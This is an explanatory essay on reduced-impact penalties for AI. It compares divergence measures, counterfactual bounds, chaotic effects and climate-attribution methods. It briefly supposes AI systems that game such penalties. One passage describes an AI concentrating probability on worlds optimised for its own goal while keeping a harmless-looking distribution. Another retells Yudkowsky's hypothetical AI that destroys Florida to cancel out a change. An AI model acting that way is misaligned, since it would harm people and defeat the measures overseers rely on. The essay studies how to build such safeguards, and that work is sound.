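If the description of the world records whether the program is running, the answer "yes" makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite by contributing the term 1 × ln(1/0). Swapping the distributions doesn't help, because the answer "no" then contributes the same term. Armstrong and Levinstein reject the measure for this reason.

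A distribution's support is the set of outcomes it allows. When two supports have no outcome in common, total variation is 1, Jensen-Shannon is ln 2 and Hellinger is √2. These values are finite, but they are also the maximums, so every plan whose support doesn't overlap with the counterfactual's gets the same score, as with the sum over complete worlds that Armstrong rejected.

The Wasserstein distance can still be used to distinguish between plans. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses it to train image generators, whose output at first hardly overlaps with real images. Its example is two distributions spread evenly along parallel lines, a distance θ apart. For any nonzero θ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, total variation is 1 and Jensen-Shannon is ln 2. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks as the lines approach each other.

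In the valley, a designer could define the distance between two outcomes as the difference in river level, plus a fixed amount c if the program is running in only one of them. The Wasserstein distance is then c + 0.10. Because c is the same for every plan, any difference between the plans' distances comes from the river. However, someone has to decide how far apart any two worlds are, including a world with a low river and one with a flooded school.

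Leaving the program out of the description also removes this infinity from the Kullback-Leibler divergence. But the divergence is still infinite if the program makes possible any other recorded outcome that was impossible before, however unlikely it remains. A forecaster might avoid this by giving every outcome some small probability, but the result then depends heavily on a guess. Suppose the program creates a 1% chance that a certain gate jams. If the forecaster puts the chance without the program at one in a million, KL(P‖Q) is 0.08. At one in a trillion, it is 0.22. No one could practically keep enough records to tell which guess is right.

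The direction of the divergence matters here too. If the program permanently rules out an outcome that would otherwise have had a 1% chance, KL(P‖Q) is only 0.01, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite. A designer worried about an agent closing off future options would need KL(Q‖P), while one worried about new dangers would need KL(P‖Q).

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that bounded Bregman divergences might do better, though they leave open whether they would. A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, and measures how far φ(P) lies above the tangent to φ at Q:

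B(P, Q) = φ(P) − φ(Q) − ∇φ(Q) · (P − Q).

Choosing φ(P) = Σ p(x) ln p(x) gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence again. The simplest bounded example is the squared Euclidean distance, Σ (p(x) − q(x))², which comes from φ(P) = Σ p(x)² and never exceeds 2.

The squared Euclidean distance is finite for distributions that don't overlap, but it then depends only on how concentrated each distribution is, which is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose N detailed worlds are equally likely with the program on, and N different ones are equally likely with it off. The squared distance is 2N × (1/N)² = 2/N, which is almost zero for large N, whatever happens in those worlds. If the program instead forced the future into a single world that was impossible with it off, the squared distance would be 1 + 1/N.

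Another proposal, to compare only the shapes of the two distributions, also relies on concentration. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many possible futures, while an unrestrained AI would concentrate it on the few that suit its goal. A designer could therefore compare the distributions' averages, variances or number of peaks.

A measure that compares only the shapes of distributions can miss a large change. Suppose a program in the valley raises the probability of a low river from 0.20 to 0.80. Both before and after, one outcome has probability 0.80 and the other 0.20, so the distributions have the same shape, although the total variation distance between them is 0.60. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution with a harmless shape over worlds that it has thoroughly optimised for its own goal.

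*The mathematics of reduced impact* contains a partial remedy, which is to multiply each world's probability by a weight, rescale the results to add up to 1, and then compare shapes. If a low river has weight 1 and any other river has weight 3, the probability of a low river becomes 0.08 with the program off and 0.57 with it on, and the shapes no longer match. The remedy works because the weights depend on which outcome is which, and the original comparison of shapes ignored that information.

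### A maximum that shrinks as the description grows

The formula that Armstrong and Levinstein write out for coarse-grained worlds is

R = max over cells of |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|,

where X is the arrival of the start signal and a cell is one combination of values for all the recorded variables. With the river as the only variable, R = 0.10. Adding the storm halves R to 0.05, although the program does exactly what it did before.

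The same happens with every irrelevant fair coin that somebody adds to the description. The coin splits each cell into two equally likely halves, and each half contains half of the original change. With k coins,

R = 0.10 / 2ᵏ.

With ten coins, R falls to about 0.0001. Total variation stays at 0.10 because each split doubles the number of cells, but their changes still add up to the same total. Armstrong and Levinstein do not work through such a case, but the figures follow from their formula.

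This is a serious problem for their proposal because they recommend recording millions or even billions of variables, and adding variables weakens a penalty that takes the maximum over combined cells. They expect more variables to make it harder for an AI to find a harmful plan with a low penalty, since the plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. That would be true if each variable had its own constraint. For example, a program that is certain to drain the river raises the probability of a low river from 0.20 to 1, but with 30 coins in the description, R is 0.80/2³⁰, which is less than one billionth.

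The formula still penalizes an AI that makes everything predictable, since one cell would then have a probability close to 1, but it misses a large change that leaves the other variables uncertain. Multiplying μ by 2ᵏ would restore the penalty if every added variable were a fair coin, but real variables have uneven probabilities and depend on one another, so there is no single correction.

Armstrong's original post considered the sum of the absolute changes over all cells. This sum is twice the total variation, so it stays at 0.20 however many coins are in the description. The later switch from a sum to a maximum introduced the problem. The paper mentions that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work, but some of them have the same problem. The square root of the sum of squared changes, for example, still shrinks by a factor of √2 with each added coin.

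The first of two simple repairs is to use the total variation distance, which is the maximum change in probability over all events. An event can combine any number of cells. "The river is low" is such an event, and its probability changes by 0.10 regardless of the coins.

The other fix is to look at each variable separately and take the largest change in the probability of any of its values. This also gives 0.10, and it requires much less information because it doesn't involve estimating how the variables are related. But it misses changes in those relationships. Suppose two villages each have a well that is dry half the time, independently of the other. If a program makes the wells run dry at the same times, each is still dry half the time, so the measured impact is zero. Yet the chance that both villages lack water has doubled from 0.25 to 0.50, and total variation is 0.50. Checking pairs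 of variables would catch this case but could miss patterns that involve three.

### Many small shifts

Checking variables separately also misses how small changes add up. Suppose a program raises the probability of a 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 in each of 100 independent binary variables. The largest change in any one variable is 0.10.

Because all the variables behave alike, we can compute the total variation from the number of ones alone. The two worlds differ most in the probability of getting at least 56 ones, which is 0.821 with the program on and 0.136 with it off, so the total variation is about 0.685. An inspector who sees all 100 variables can guess correctly 84% of the time whether the program ran, compared with 55% for one who sees a single variable.

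The Hellinger distance H provides a check on this calculation. When the variables are independent, 1 − H²/2 for the whole description is the product of its values for the separate variables. Each of the 100 variables contributes 0.99494, so the product is 0.99494¹⁰⁰, or about 0.60. Bounds given by Polyanskiy and Wu then put the total variation between 0.40 and 0.80, which is consistent with the direct calculation.

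Total variation cannot exceed 1, so it stops distinguishing between plans when there are enough variables. The same bounds show that it is above 0.99 for 1,000 variables whose probabilities shift from 0.5 to 0.6, and for a billion independent variables whose probabilities shift only from 0.5 to 0.5001. At the scale that Armstrong and Levinstein have in mind, total variation could therefore give almost the maximum penalty for changes that nobody would notice in any one variable. Their formula's penalty is too weak, but replacing it with total variation can make the penalty strong for every plan.

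Other measures keep growing as more variables shift. The Kullback-Leibler divergence adds up over independent variables, as Gibbs and Su note, so 100 shifts of 0.020 nats make about 2.0 nats. The Wasserstein distance also adds up if the distance between two worlds is the number of variables on which they differ, giving 10 for the 100 shifted variables and 100 for 1,000. A designer who uses either measure implicitly decides whether a hundred small shifts should count as much as one large one.

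### Which functions the comparison covers

Several of these measures have a common form. Choose a class F of functions that assign a number to every outcome, and find the one whose expected value differs most between the two worlds:

γ(P, Q) = max over f in F of |E_P f − E_Q f|.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study this family, the integral probability metrics. (For infinite classes, the maximum may be a limit that no single function reaches.) The class F determines the measure:

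- all functions with values between 0 and 1 give total variation
- all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance give the Wasserstein distance
- all functions of limited size in the space that a kernel defines give the maximum mean discrepancy.

The Kullback-Leibler, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger measures belong to a different family, the f-divergences. These have the form Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0, so they depend only on the ratios between probabilities. Total variation belongs to both families, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that it is the only nontrivial measure that does.

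For an impact penalty, each function in F can stand for something that a person might care about. Armstrong and Levinstein's second formula makes this explicit. They choose a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, which score worlds according to different preferences, and a large set ℱ of facts about the world. The penalty is

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|.

For any fixed collection of facts S, this is an integral probability metric with the utility functions 𝒰 as F. If S is empty and 𝒰 contains only the fishery's income, R is 10,000 euros. If 𝒰 contains only the income of a business that depends on storms, R is zero. If 𝒰 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, R is the total variation distance.

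Taking the maximum over facts makes the penalty stricter. Suppose the snow upstream is thin in half of all years. In those years, the program raises the chance of a low river from 0.40 to 0.60, and in other years the river is never low. The averages are still 0.20 and 0.30, a difference of 0.10, but the difference given thin snow is 0.20. The fishery's entry in the penalty therefore rises from 10,000 to 20,000 euros. If the facts are detailed enough to determine whether the river will be low, the difference in some cases is 1, so a designer has to limit the facts as carefully as the utilities.

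The utilities also need a common scale, because R is infinite if 𝒰 contains a function that the program affects along with every multiple of it. Like the list of recorded variables, 𝒰 must leave out anything that depends directly on whether the program is running. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another very capable system, could propose a set that covers what people might actually value, and designers could then add other functions as a precaution.

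Limiting the set of utility functions can avoid the saturation of total variation. In the example with 100 variables, if the only utility is the share of variables equal to 1, its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so R is 0.10 instead of 0.685. If the set also includes a utility that is 1 when at least 56 variables equal 1, and 0 otherwise, R goes back to 0.685. Small shifts therefore add up only if some function in the set depends on their combined effect.

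### Pairing the two worlds

We can also understand total variation and the Wasserstein distance by pairing the outcomes of the two worlds. A coupling is a joint distribution that pairs them while keeping each world's probabilities unchanged. Here are three couplings for the valley, in months out of 100.

| River | Same noise | Independent noise | Opposed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low in both worlds | 20 | 6 | 0 |
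| Low only with the program on | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Low only with the program off | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| Low in neither | 70 | 56 | 50 |
| Months that differ | 10 | 38 | 50 |

In every column, the river is low in 30 months with the program on and 20 with it off. The first and last columns correspond to the two causal models from the earlier discussion of counterfactuals, which no experiment could tell apart. The total variation distance is the smallest share of differing pairs that any coupling can achieve:

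TV(P, Q) = min over couplings of Pr(x ≠ y),

where x is the outcome with the program on and y the outcome with it off. In the valley, the minimum is 0.10, because the program adds ten low months and no pairing can hide them. The program may in fact change the outcome in many more months than that, as in the last column. Total variation is therefore a lower bound on how often the two worlds really differ.

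The Wasserstein distance also uses the best coupling, but it weights each pair by the distance between its members:

W(P, Q) = min over couplings of E[d(x, y)].

The Wasserstein distance equals total variation if any two different outcomes count as one unit apart. With other distances between outcomes, the weighting can reverse which plan has the larger impact. Suppose the river's level without the program is known with certainty. One plan lowers it by 1 centimetre for certain, and another has a 1% chance of lowering it by 100 centimetres. The Wasserstein distance is 1 centimetre for both. Total variation is 1 for the harmless plan and 0.01 for the dangerous one, if the description records the level to the centimetre. A designer who wants the rare large drop to count for more could square the distances, which gives 1 for the first plan and 100 for the second.

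Couplings are also useful when the exact distance is too hard to calculate. Any coupling gives an upper bound on total variation or the Wasserstein distance, and any function in the matching class F gives a lower bound. In the valley example, the first coupling shows that total variation is at most 0.10, and the event "the river is low" shows that it is at least 0.10. An auditor could check such bounds without repeating the search that produced them.

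### What coarse-graining can hide

Describing the world in terms of cells leaves out most of what happens in it. If the measure of impact is an f-divergence, this loss of detail can hide a difference between the two worlds but can never create or enlarge one. This result is called the data-processing inequality.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It cannot be larger under a coarse description than under a detailed one, because every event in the coarse description is also an event in the detailed one.

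For other f-divergences, suppose that two cells have probabilities p₁ and p₂ with the program on and q₁ and q₂ with it off, where q₁ and q₂ are above zero. Merging them gives the ratio

(p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂),

which is the average of p₁/q₁ and p₂/q₂ with weights q₁/(q₁ + q₂) and q₂/(q₁ + q₂). Because f is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Multiplying by q₁ + q₂ gives

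(q₁ + q₂) f((p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂)) ≤ q₁ f(p₁/q₁) + q₂ f(p₂/q₂).

The merged cell therefore contributes no more than the two separate cells did. Any coarse-graining into finitely many cells is a series of such merges. Polyanskiy and Wu prove the general version, which also covers zero probabilities and instruments that record the world with random errors.

In the valley, removing the storm from the description leaves total variation at 0.10, while removing the river reduces it to zero. Adding detail to a description never lowers the total variation. A large impact in a coarse description is therefore real if the probabilities are right, but a small one might only mean that the description omits the variables that changed. Choosing which variables to include is a separate problem.

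A commenter under Armstrong's post used the same principle to deal with the program's own presence. The commenter proposed sealing the program in a box, averaging over everything that might be inside, and comparing what remains using the trace distance, which extends total variation to quantum states. Averaging is a form of coarse-graining, so it cannot increase the measured difference.

The inequality is also a quick test for a proposed penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum over cells fails it, because removing the storm raises R from 0.05 to 0.10. The squared Euclidean distance also fails, rising from 0.01 to 0.02. Polyanskiy and Wu cite a result that the f-divergences are the only measures that add up one term per cell and pass the test for every finite description. The Wasserstein distance passes if merging cells never increases the distance between outcomes.

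| Measure | Detects | Ignores | Needs as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | A change in the probability of any recorded event | How far apart outcomes are | Both joint distributions |
| Kullback-Leibler | Changes in ratios, above all for outcomes that are nearly impossible in the second world | How far apart outcomes are | Both joint distributions, with no zeros in the second where the first is positive |
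| Jensen-Shannon | Changes in ratios, with a finite maximum | How far apart outcomes are | Both joint distributions |
| Hellinger | Changes in probability, with more weight on rare outcomes | How far apart outcomes are | Both joint distributions |
| Wasserstein | How much probability moves and how far | Differences between outcomes at distance zero | Both joint distributions and a distance between outcomes |
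| Maximum mean discrepancy | Differences in the features that the kernel compares | Differences that the kernel does not register | Both joint distributions or samples from them, and a kernel |
| Maximum over utility functions | A change in the expected value of any listed utility | Changes that affect no listed utility | Utilities on a common scale, a set of facts and expected values in both worlds |
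| Maximum over cells | A future concentrated in a few cells | Large changes spread over many cells | The probability of every cell in both worlds |
| Maximum over separate variables | A large change in any one variable | Changes in how variables go together, and the sum of small shifts | Each variable's own distribution in both worlds |

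## Chaotic effects: changed outcomes and changed probabilities

When the program in the valley opens a gate, it moves some water and a little air. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions grow until the later weather is completely different. The program may therefore cause some storms and prevent others, even though the probability of a storm is 0.50 whether the program is on or off. A designer could measure how often the outcome would have been different without the program, or how much the program changes the probability of a storm. The first measure could be as high as 1 here, while the second is zero.

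### How often the outcome could differ

Let p₁ be the probability of an outcome with the program on and p₀ its probability with the program off. Let a be the share of worlds in which the outcome occurs either way. It then occurs only with the program on in a share p₁ − a, and only with the program off in a share p₀ − a. Adding these gives the share of worlds in which the program makes a difference:

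D = p₁ + p₀ − 2a.

Because no share can be negative, a is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₀. It is also at least p₁ + p₀ − 1, since two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 have to overlap. These limits give

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ D ≤ min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀).

For the river, a lies between 0 and 0.20, so D lies between 0.10 and 0.50. For the storm, a lies between 0 and 0.50, so D can be anything from 0 to 1. If D is 0, the program never affects whether there is a storm, and if D is 1, it always does. The same reasoning works for outcomes with more than two levels, such as a low, medium or high river. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) sets out the constraints for that case.

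An inspector who asks about one particular month needs only part of D. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities, which in the valley are as follows:

- The probability of necessity is the share of months with the program on and a low river in which the river would not have been low without the program.
- The probability of sufficiency is the share of months with the program off and no low river in which the program would have made the river low.
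- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of all months in which the river is low with the program and not low without it.

The last of these is p₁ − a, so it lies between 0.10 and 0.30. If a coin toss decides when the program runs, dividing this range by p₁ gives a probability of necessity between 0.33 and 1, and dividing it by 1 − p₀ gives a probability of sufficiency between 0.125 and 0.375. Tian and Pearl prove that bounds of this kind cannot be narrowed without further assumptions.

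The probability of necessity is at least 1 − p₀/p₁ when p₁ is larger than p₀. Tian and Pearl use this bound to explain a rule that courts have often applied, which assigns responsibility when an exposure more than doubles a risk. Doubling the risk guarantees that the probability is at least one half, the usual standard in civil cases. The program raises the risk of a low river by a factor of only 1.5, so a fishery would lose under this rule, even though the program may have been necessary for every low month that occurred while it ran.

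### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest extra assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the program never prevents a low river. Then D is exactly 0.10 and the probability of necessity is one third, as in the original valley model.

Monotonicity also lets an analyst correct for the operators' habits. In the records where operators run the program mostly in dry months, the river is low in 39% of months with the program on and 11% of months with it off. Half of all months have the program on, so 19.5% of months have both the program on and a low river. An analyst who ignored the weather would put the probability of necessity at 1 − 0.11/0.39 = 0.72. Tian and Pearl's correction adds

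(P(low | off) − P(low | do(off))) / P(low and on) = (0.11 − 0.20)/0.195 = −0.46,

which leaves 0.26. The true figure is this low because many of the months in which operators chose to run the program would have had a low river anyway.

Records and experiments together can refute monotonicity. If it holds, the overall share of low months in the records must lie between the shares found in experiments with the program always off and always on. In the valley, the recorded share is 0.25 and the experimental shares are 0.20 and 0.30, so the data are consistent with monotonicity. They don't prove it, since a model without monotonicity could give the same three numbers.

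Monotonicity is much harder to defend for the storm because it rules out butterfly effects in advance. The probability of a storm is 0.50 with or without the program, so if the program never prevents a storm, it can never cause one either, and D is zero.

Knowing more about the causes can also narrow the range. For example, a weather pattern that the program cannot affect might make a storm 90% likely in half of all months and 10% likely in the others, whether the program is on or off. The program can then change the outcome in at most 20% of the months of each kind, so D is at most 0.20 instead of 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial causal knowledge in this way to exclude some possible pairings between the two worlds.

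Systems with many possible states need a different assumption. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which two actions lead to four states with these probabilities.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

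A programmer could simulate each action by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments of these lengths and drawing a random number. If the segments run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, any number between 0.25 and 0.50 gives state 2 under the first action and state 3 under the second. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number gives state 4 under the second action. No data can show which order is right, because changing the order doesn't change the probabilities under either action.

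The switch to state 3 is odd, since the second action makes that state less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules it out. Under this condition, the outcome can switch from the observed state to another only if the change of action multiplies the other state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. Here the factors are 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the outcome can switch from state 2 only to state 4.

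Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each state's probability and picks the state with the largest total. To find what would have happened under the other action, one keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. In the example, a system that reached state 2 would still have reached it under the other action with probability 0.77, and would have reached state 4 with probability 0.23. Over all four states, the two actions lead to different results in 40% of cases. The minimum for any pairing is 30%, so using the same random numbers does not always give the closest match. It does when there are only two outcomes, because counterfactual stability then implies monotonicity.

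Oberst and Sontag tested the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A learned treatment policy looked better than the doctors' policy but was worse. The method picked out the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would have lived under the learned policy. One of these cases exposed the mistake. The learned policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the model had no record of blood sugar. The pairing helped find the error even though the counterfactual it produced was wrong.

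Shared noise is easier to justify when a computer generated it. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) replayed episodes in which a language model configured a mobile network, keeping the model's random numbers but changing the user's request. They also used a simulator to infer the random conditions in the network. Across 100 tests, their average error in predicting network speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run under the new request. Unlike a valley, their "real" network was itself a simulation, so they could check their predictions by rerunning it with the same random seed.

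Some noise may have no hidden cause. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies mechanisms that remain random even when every cause is fixed. If there are no hidden causes, the outcomes with and without the program are independent. The river's outcome then differs in 38% of worlds, as in the earlier coupling with independent noise, and the storm's differs in 50%. The storm figure depends on the model including the program among the storm's causes. If the model leaves the program out, the storm keeps its actual outcome and D falls to zero, although the probabilities are the same.

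Watson and Beckers also allow for hidden causes that influence an outcome without fully determining it. The table gives the resulting range for D when the probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the hidden causes are.

| Assumption | River differs | Storm differs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 |
| Monotonicity or shared Gumbel noise | 0.10 | 0 |
| Random mechanism, no hidden causes | 0.38 | 0.50 |
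| Random mechanism, hidden causes that keep each probability between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.82 |

Without such assumptions, the bounds are the same as for deterministic models. A penalty based on D would therefore depend largely on assumptions that no experiment could confirm, whereas experiments can estimate p₁ − p₀ directly.

### Estimating first and subtracting second

Armstrong anticipated this problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He wrote that the penalty should estimate the probability of each group of worlds with the AI and without it, and then take the difference. Estimating the difference directly would bring in chaotic effects. For example, he might suspect that the AI would cause a hurricane elsewhere in the world, and know that the difference was large without knowing where the hurricane would be.

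The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters. Let d be 1 if an outcome occurs only with the program on, −1 if it occurs only with the program off, and 0 otherwise. Averaging first gives |E(d)| = |p₁ − p₀|, so storms that the program causes cancel out storms that it prevents. Taking absolute values first gives E|d| = D, which counts both.

In a numerical version of Armstrong's example, a hurricane hits exactly one of 100 towns. Each town has a 0.01 probability of being hit with or without the AI, so the measured impact is zero. But if the hurricane's path in one world is independent of its path in the other, it hits a different town in 99% of pairs of worlds.

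Better information can reveal effects that cancel out on average. Suppose the program raises the probability of a storm from 0.4 to 0.6 when the wind is from the west, and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 when the wind is from the east, with each wind equally likely. A forecaster who cannot observe the wind finds no effect, while one who can finds an effect of 0.20 every month. In general,

|E(d)| ≤ E|E(d | information)| ≤ E|d|.

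On average, then, better information can raise the measured impact but never lower it. Armstrong and Levinstein see an AI's poor forecasts of chaotic variables as an advantage because they help separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But the same action incurs a larger penalty as the forecaster improves, so a μ that suits one system may prevent a better forecaster from doing anything.

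Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals reverses the order, treating an AI as having low impact if its existence would be undetectable later. It measures this by the expected absolute difference between two probabilities, as judged by an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that such a predictor, given a full record of the future, might always be able to tell that the AI ran, in which case butterfly effects would count as impact again.

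### An argument about a sneeze

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected under Armstrong's post that physics is too unstable for any impact to stay small. In his example, an AI correctly answers "yes" to a mathematical question. Its user sneezes on seeing the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. (Yudkowsky's AI then destroys Florida itself to cancel the change.)

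Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that this effect would not register in the penalty. The sneeze may contribute to the hurricane, but so do a vast number of other events that the AI cannot predict. Knowing about the sneeze therefore barely changes the AI's estimate of the probability of a hurricane.

Christiano's model treats the hurricane as the exclusive-or of many events, meaning that it occurs if an odd number of them occur. Write xᵢ = 1 if event i occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability that it occurs. The number 1 − 2xᵢ is then −1 or 1, and the product of these numbers over all events is −1 exactly when a hurricane occurs. If the events are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

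P(hurricane) = ½ (1 − ∏(1 − 2pᵢ)).

If the AI decides whether one event occurs, that event's factor is either 1 or −1. Its decision therefore changes the probability of a hurricane by

∏ |1 − 2pᵢ|,

where the product runs over all the other events. With ten others, each with a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If just one of them is a fair coin toss, the change is exactly zero. Yet in every possible world, the AI's decision determines whether the hurricane occurs, so D is 1.

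| Probability of each of the ten other events | Change in the probability of a hurricane |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 |

A commenter called wedrifid pointed out that the change is above zero if the AI has some information about every other event, even if that information is far from perfect. Christiano answered that the change still shrinks exponentially with the number of events about which the AI is uncertain, and that a probability of 2 to the power of minus a billion is zero for practical purposes. The formula supports both points. With a million other events and 99% confidence about each one, the change would be above zero but negligible.

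Christiano added that the argument doesn't need true randomness. Yao's XOR lemma, a result in computer science, implies that combining many events that are each somewhat hard to compute gives an outcome that is extremely hard to compute. An AI with limited computing power would then be as uncertain about a deterministic hurricane as about a random one.

This depends on the events being independent, however. If the ten other events come in five pairs, and the two events in each pair always occur together or not at all, the number that occur is always even. The AI's decision then determines whether there is a hurricane, even if each of the other events has a probability of 0.4.

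Elections can be sensitive to small changes, but they don't behave like an exclusive-or, because they add votes up. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves apricots at breakfast to an undecided voter, who therefore votes for Alice instead of Bob and decides an election. They argue that this impact should count as low, because any number of small things could have swung such a close election. If a million other people vote by tossing fair coins, the chance of a tie is about 0.0008. Switching the remaining vote from Bob to Alice changes the result with that probability, and raises Alice's probability of winning by the same amount. A small impact on the probability therefore does mean that the outcome rarely changes, unlike in the hurricane example, where it changes every time.

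The main reply to Christiano was that some effects of an answer are predictable. In wedrifid's example, a user asks whether a computer program ever halts. The answer is yes, and it proves a theorem that leads to a new understanding of physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The AI can foresee that the answer will change the world, though not exactly how. Refusing to answer may be worse, because it would reveal how important the question is. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable chain like this is enough to show that not every effect will get lost in the noise.

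Christiano responded by limiting what the penalty covers. It would count only effects outside the AI's box over the next hour. People would destroy everything in the box except the answer, which they would read after the hour was over. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure still added anything if the AI cared about nothing after the next hour, its answer was short and the computer was destroyed. Christiano said he had only wanted to show that accidental effects, such as those of electrons moving in a circuit, are not a problem. He doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that still let an AI do useful work.

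The exclusive-or argument is valid for accidental effects, as long as they depend on many independent events that the AI cannot predict. It does not apply to effects that the AI can foresee, and useful answers usually have such effects.

Armstrong wanted to choose variables that are unpredictable after small changes but somewhat predictable after large ones. For instance, an AI might foresee that news of its own success will raise a stock index, but perhaps not how much it will fluctuate. If the AI could "unravel the butterfly effect" for even one variable, it would face a large penalty and do nothing. This would be safe, but the AI would become less useful as it got better at predicting.

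### How climate scientists compare two worlds

Climate scientists regularly measure the effect of an intervention on a chaotic system. To find out whether human emissions contributed to a heatwave, they run a climate model many times with the emissions and many times without them. Comparing a single summer in two runs would mostly reveal chance differences in the weather. The researchers instead estimate the probability of a heatwave in each set of runs, p₁ with emissions and p₀ without, and then compare the two, which is the order Armstrong recommended. They usually report the fraction of attributable risk:

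FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁.

In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015), Hannart, Pearl and colleagues apply this to the 2003 European heatwave. They follow Stott and colleagues (2004) in defining the event as a summer at least 1.6°C above the European average. They put its probability in any one year at 0.008 (once in 125 years) with emissions and 0.0008 (once in 1,250 years) without them, so the FAR is 0.9.

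If emissions never prevent such a heatwave, the FAR is also the probability of necessity. The probability of sufficiency is

1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − 0.992/0.9992 = 0.0072.

Emissions were therefore very likely necessary for the heatwave but far from sufficient. Hannart and colleagues compare this to someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The shot was necessary for the injury, but such a shot would almost never hit anyone. They also use this distinction to answer the objection that no single event can be attributed to emissions because every event has several causes. That objection assumes that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient.

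Hannart and colleagues consider it physically unrealistic that emissions could prevent many kinds of event, such as a heatwave, that would otherwise have occurred. This is doubtful for a single summer, because emissions also change the day-to-day weather and could by chance make an otherwise hot summer cloudy. Even without Hannart and colleagues' assumption, 0.9 is a lower bound on the probability of necessity, because the emissions are external to the model's weather. The same bound for the river is only 0.33. A large increase in the probability of a rare event therefore supports a strong claim about necessity even when nobody can pair individual worlds.

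The probabilities are a bigger source of uncertainty. Climate models simplify the real climate, and researchers often have enough computing time for only 10 to 100 runs, far too few to count events that occur once in a thousand years. They therefore fit a curve to the hottest simulated summers to estimate how likely even hotter ones are. For a heatwave like the one in 2003, this gave an average interval of 100 to 1,000 years with emissions and 350 to 2,500 years without them. Hannart and colleagues picked one value from each range as an illustration. Picking 100 years with emissions and 2,500 without would raise the FAR to 0.96, while picking 1,000 and 350 would make the heatwave less likely with emissions than without.

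Researchers can also fit a statistical model to past observations and use it, instead of a climate model, to estimate what would have happened without emissions. This is faster, which is useful just after a disaster, and the conclusion is more credible if both methods give similar results.

The definition of the event matters as much as the method. In an invented example, emissions warm every summer by 1°C, and summer temperatures follow a bell curve. The standard deviation, a measure of typical year-to-year variation, is 1°C for a region and 2°C for a single city, because local differences partly cancel in a regional average.

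| Event, relative to the average without emissions | p₀ | p₁ | Necessity (FAR) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region is above average | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Region is at least 2°C above | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Region is at least 3°C above | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| City is at least 2°C above | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

A higher threshold raises the probability of necessity and lowers the probability of sufficiency. With the same threshold and the same warming, the FAR is 0.86 for the region and 0.49 for the city.

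The length of the period has a similar effect. Hannart and colleagues consider the probability of at least one such heatwave in 200 years. If the yearly probabilities stay constant, this probability is 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ = 0.80 with emissions and 1 − 0.9992²⁰⁰ = 0.15 without them. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are then both about 0.8, so emissions become a likely sufficient cause as well. Hannart and colleagues acknowledge that constant probabilities are unrealistic because the climate warmed gradually. Allowing for this would lower the probabilities of both necessity and sufficiency, especially sufficiency.

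The designer of an impact penalty also has to choose whether to measure a change in probability as a ratio or as a difference. Emissions made the 2003 heatwave ten times as likely, but they raised its probability in any one year by only 0.0072. Under a penalty based on the difference, that increase would count less than a tenth as much as the program's effect on the river.

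## Measuring influence in bits

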